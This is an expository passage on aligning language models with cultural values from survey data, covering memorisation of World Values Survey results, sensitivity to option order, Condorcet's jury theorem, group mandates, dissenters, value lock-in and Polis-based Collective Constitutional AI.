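The WVS publishes its data and national results, and much of the writing about them is online. A language model may therefore have learned the national results before anyone tests it on them. Holding back some respondents, or even a whole country, from the fine-tuning data doesn't prevent this.

Chen and colleagues limited their GSS data to 2016–2024 partly for this reason. They argue that memorised results would help a model match national distributions but wouldn't explain its failure to predict individuals or its exaggeration of group differences. That is a fair defence of their negative findings, but it doesn't support other researchers' reports that a model matches a country well, because memorisation would produce the same result.

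A cleaner test would use answers that no model could have seen. Researchers could record a model's predictions for the eighth wave of the WVS before the results come out. They could also compare the model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop on the newer questions would suggest that the model had memorized the older answers, though it could also mean that opinion had changed.

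### From multiple choice to conversation

A model's answer to a survey question is weak evidence of a stable value if reordering the options can change it. When Chen and colleagues reversed the options in the GSS questions, about 10% of the predictions from the two Claude models changed, compared with 1 to 3% when they repeated the same prompt. On the WVS, reversing the options changed 14% of one model's predictions and 23% of the other's.

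Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a 2025 paper by Khan and colleagues that tested three assumptions behind survey tests of cultural alignment and found that all three failed. The assumptions were that a model's apparent values stay the same when the format changes, that its alignment on some issues predicts its alignment on others, and that prompts can reliably steer it towards a culture.

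A conversation also calls for judgements that no survey question covers. Someone who asks how to tell their parents about a career change may want the chatbot to balance respect for parents against independence. The chatbot can't work out how to do that just from knowing that the user's group strongly agrees with "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud". In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that static questionnaires miss signals about values from open-ended conversation.

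Training on scenarios as well as survey data may help models reflect cultural differences. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that fine-tuning on WVS data alone adapted models poorly to different cultures and made them lose some factual knowledge. Adding descriptions of what people consider acceptable in particular situations made the models' cultural differences clearer.

### From "this group agrees" to "the model should act so"

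Even with a perfect record of what a group thinks, a developer needs a further premise to justify making those views a rule for a model. The premise might be that the group is probably right, that its members have authorised the model to act on their views, or that following their views makes their lives better.

Li examines the last of these, which many alignment methods take for granted. People can be misinformed about what would help them, and people with few options may have learned to want little. Surveys record what people say, which can differ from what they do. A group's members may also agree about how other people should live. If nearly everyone in a community says women should stay at home, satisfying that preference won't necessarily benefit the women.

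For some questions, a group's agreement is enough to justify an answer. If people in a country consider it rude to use first names with strangers, it is rude there, because manners depend on what people expect. A chatbot drafting a letter for someone in that country should follow the custom. Tomašev and colleagues describe norms in much this way, as adaptations that help people coordinate. Agreement is a much weaker justification when people think the question has a right answer, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

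#### Agreement as evidence of being right

The best-known argument that a majority is likely to be right is *Condorcet's jury theorem*, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and people judge independently, each with the same chance of being right, above 50%. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one person, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

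The theorem also applies when people are worse than chance. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. Agreement is therefore good evidence only if people are better than chance at this kind of question, and counting votes can't establish that.

Independence is a bigger problem for demographic groups. Suppose all 101 people learned their answer from the same religious school, and the school is right 60% of the time. They will all agree, but they will be right only 60% of the time because they are repeating one judgement. If they had learned from three such schools, independent of each other and equally influential, the majority would be right about 65% of the time, the same as for three people thinking for themselves.

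Most groups aren't this extreme, but even slight dependence between members' errors makes averaging their judgements much less informative. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.1, averaging the judgements of 101 people is about as informative as averaging those of nine independent people.

The attributes that best define a group, such as religion and country, often do so because members had similar teachers, laws and media. This shared background also makes their agreement weaker evidence that their values are right. Agreement between people with very different backgrounds is stronger evidence, since they are less likely to share the same mistake. On this argument, a developer looking for values that are probably right should look for answers that are common across groups, rather than for groups with distinctive answers.

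Members of a tradition who agree may be drawing on many people's experience over generations, rather than repeating one person's guess. This is plausible for practical matters, such as how to settle disputes between neighbours. But a survey can't show whether a belief survived because it worked or because nobody was free to question it.

#### Agreement as a mandate

People can also have a right to decide something whether or not they are likely to be correct. Voters, for example, choose a government, which has authority to act on their behalf. Someone might argue that a model should follow a group's views for the same reason.

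However, researchers create groups such as people in their fifties or retired Catholics in Brazil by sorting a dataset. The members of these groups have never decided together what a chatbot should do. WVS respondents answered questions about their own lives and opinions, and had no reason to think their answers would set rules for a chatbot. Some might have answered differently if they had known.

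Some groups can give a mandate for particular values. A professional body, for example, can adopt a code of ethics through a procedure its members recognise, and they can change the code later. In Li's healthcare example, nurses may be trained to focus on the whole patient and physicians on diagnosis and treatment, while both follow principles such as patient autonomy. There is a stronger case for training a model that assists nurses to follow the profession's standards than the average answer of people who ticked "nurse" on a questionnaire.

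Most people also belong to several groups. A young Muslim engineer in Germany belongs to groups defined by age, religion, occupation and country, and those groups may disagree. The survey data doesn't determine which group should speak for the engineer, and the engineer may not want any of them to.

Li recommends involving members of affected groups directly, and cites work by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI and produced different ones from the developers'. But taking part requires time and organisation, so the groups with the fewest resources may have the least influence.

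#### What happens to dissenters

A developer who keeps only the answers on which a group agrees, as DVMap's filter does, removes the views of group members who disagree. If a community splits 80 to 20 on a question, a chatbot trained on the majority's answer will make the wrong assumption about one user in five. The dissenters may be the people with most at stake, such as gay members of a conservative religious community or young people whom an older generation expects to obey.

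Wu and colleagues warn that methods that generate groups artificially may also exclude real minorities when they remove combinations of attributes that seem implausible. For example, a language model might reject a combination of ethnicity and religion as too unlikely, even though thousands of people have both.

Dissent is also how many values change. Tomašev and colleagues use a mathematical model to study what happens when an AI assistant keeps a record of its user's values and draws the user back towards it. After each step, the new record is

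M′ = (1 − λ)M + λV,

where M is the old record, V is the user's current values and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. If λ is 0.1 and the user's values change once and for all, the record will have covered only 65% of the change after ten steps. Meanwhile, the assistant's influence pulls the user back towards the old values. In their simulations this can lead to *value lock-in*, in which individuals and whole groups fail to adapt to new circumstances. A model trained once on a survey is the extreme case, because λ is zero until the developer trains it again. The simulations show that lock-in follows from these assumptions, but not how strongly real assistants influence people.

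### Two defences of group data

A developer might not claim that the group is right or that it has given a mandate. The model might be meant only to predict what the group would say, perhaps to help a charity test the wording of a leaflet. Prediction doesn't require justifying the group's views, and a model that accurately predicts prejudiced answers is working as intended.

This defence works as long as the forecasts are used only as forecasts. Their accuracy then matters a great deal, and Chen and colleagues found that a table of real answers did as well as or better than their models. The defence stops working once a chatbot guesses a user's group and changes its advice to fit, because the developer is then acting on the group's views and needs a reason to do so.

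The other defence is that every developer has to choose some training target, and a crude group may still represent people better than one overall majority. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population, and 80% of the majority would say yes to a question but only 30% of the minority would.

| Policy | Majority members who get their own answer | Minority members who get their own answer | Everyone |
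|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Each group's most common answer | 80% | 70% | 79% |

The overall gain is only 4 points, but the share of the minority who get the right answer more than doubles, which is a strong argument against ignoring groups altogether. There is no gain if both groups have the same most common answer. The 30% of the minority who would say yes now get the wrong answer because of their group, when the general policy would have suited them. Where possible, a chatbot could avoid this by asking users what they think.

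### Grouping people by their opinions

Developers can also group people by their answers rather than their demographics, much as value profiles use answers to describe individuals. *Polis*, a program Taiwan has used for public consultations, works this way. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements by others. The software then clusters people who vote alike and shows which statements the clusters agree on and which divide them.

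In 2023, for a project called *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants cast more than 38,000 votes, and the software found two opinion groups. The researchers kept statements that were well supported in both groups, turned them into a set of principles, and trained a model to follow them. This model was less biased on a standard test of social stereotypes than a model trained on principles that Anthropic had written, and it performed about as well on language and mathematics.

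The statements were chosen by *group-aware consensus*, which is roughly the product of the levels of agreement in each group. If one opinion group has 800 members and the other has 200, the two groups' levels of agreement still count equally.

| Statement | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
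| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple majority vote would favour statement A, but group-aware consensus favours B, because the larger group can't outvote the smaller one. The method identifies agreement across groups, whereas DVMap identifies it within them. It also has a better claim to a mandate, since participants knew they were proposing rules for an AI system.

Using opinion groups also has limits. People in each group agree because of how the software formed the group. A developer can't place a new user in a group without first asking for some of their opinions. Rejecting every statement that any group dislikes tends to leave broad principles that few people would oppose, which may give little guidance on the questions where people disagree most.

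People who disagree about an issue may still agree about how to settle it. In an online survey of about 1,000 Americans, around 20% strongly agreed and 45% strongly disagreed that abortion before the end of the first trimester is immoral. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their moral views in the next ten years.

The survey then asked what makes a good social policy and offered seven procedures or standards, including a democratic decision, a debate between well-intentioned experts and long reflection. Respondents imagined a future society of intelligent, educated and well-meaning people using each one. On average, they approved of six of the seven even if the result was the opposite of their own view on abortion. The exception was relying on what their friends and family agree with.

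If these answers reflect what people would accept, a developer might find more support for following a fair procedure than any group's current opinions. But people tend to agree with statements in surveys, and most respondents expected the procedures to lead closer to their own views. Accepting defeat is also easier in an imaginary society than in a real one. The respondents weren't a representative sample of Americans, and nobody asked them whether an AI system should follow the result.
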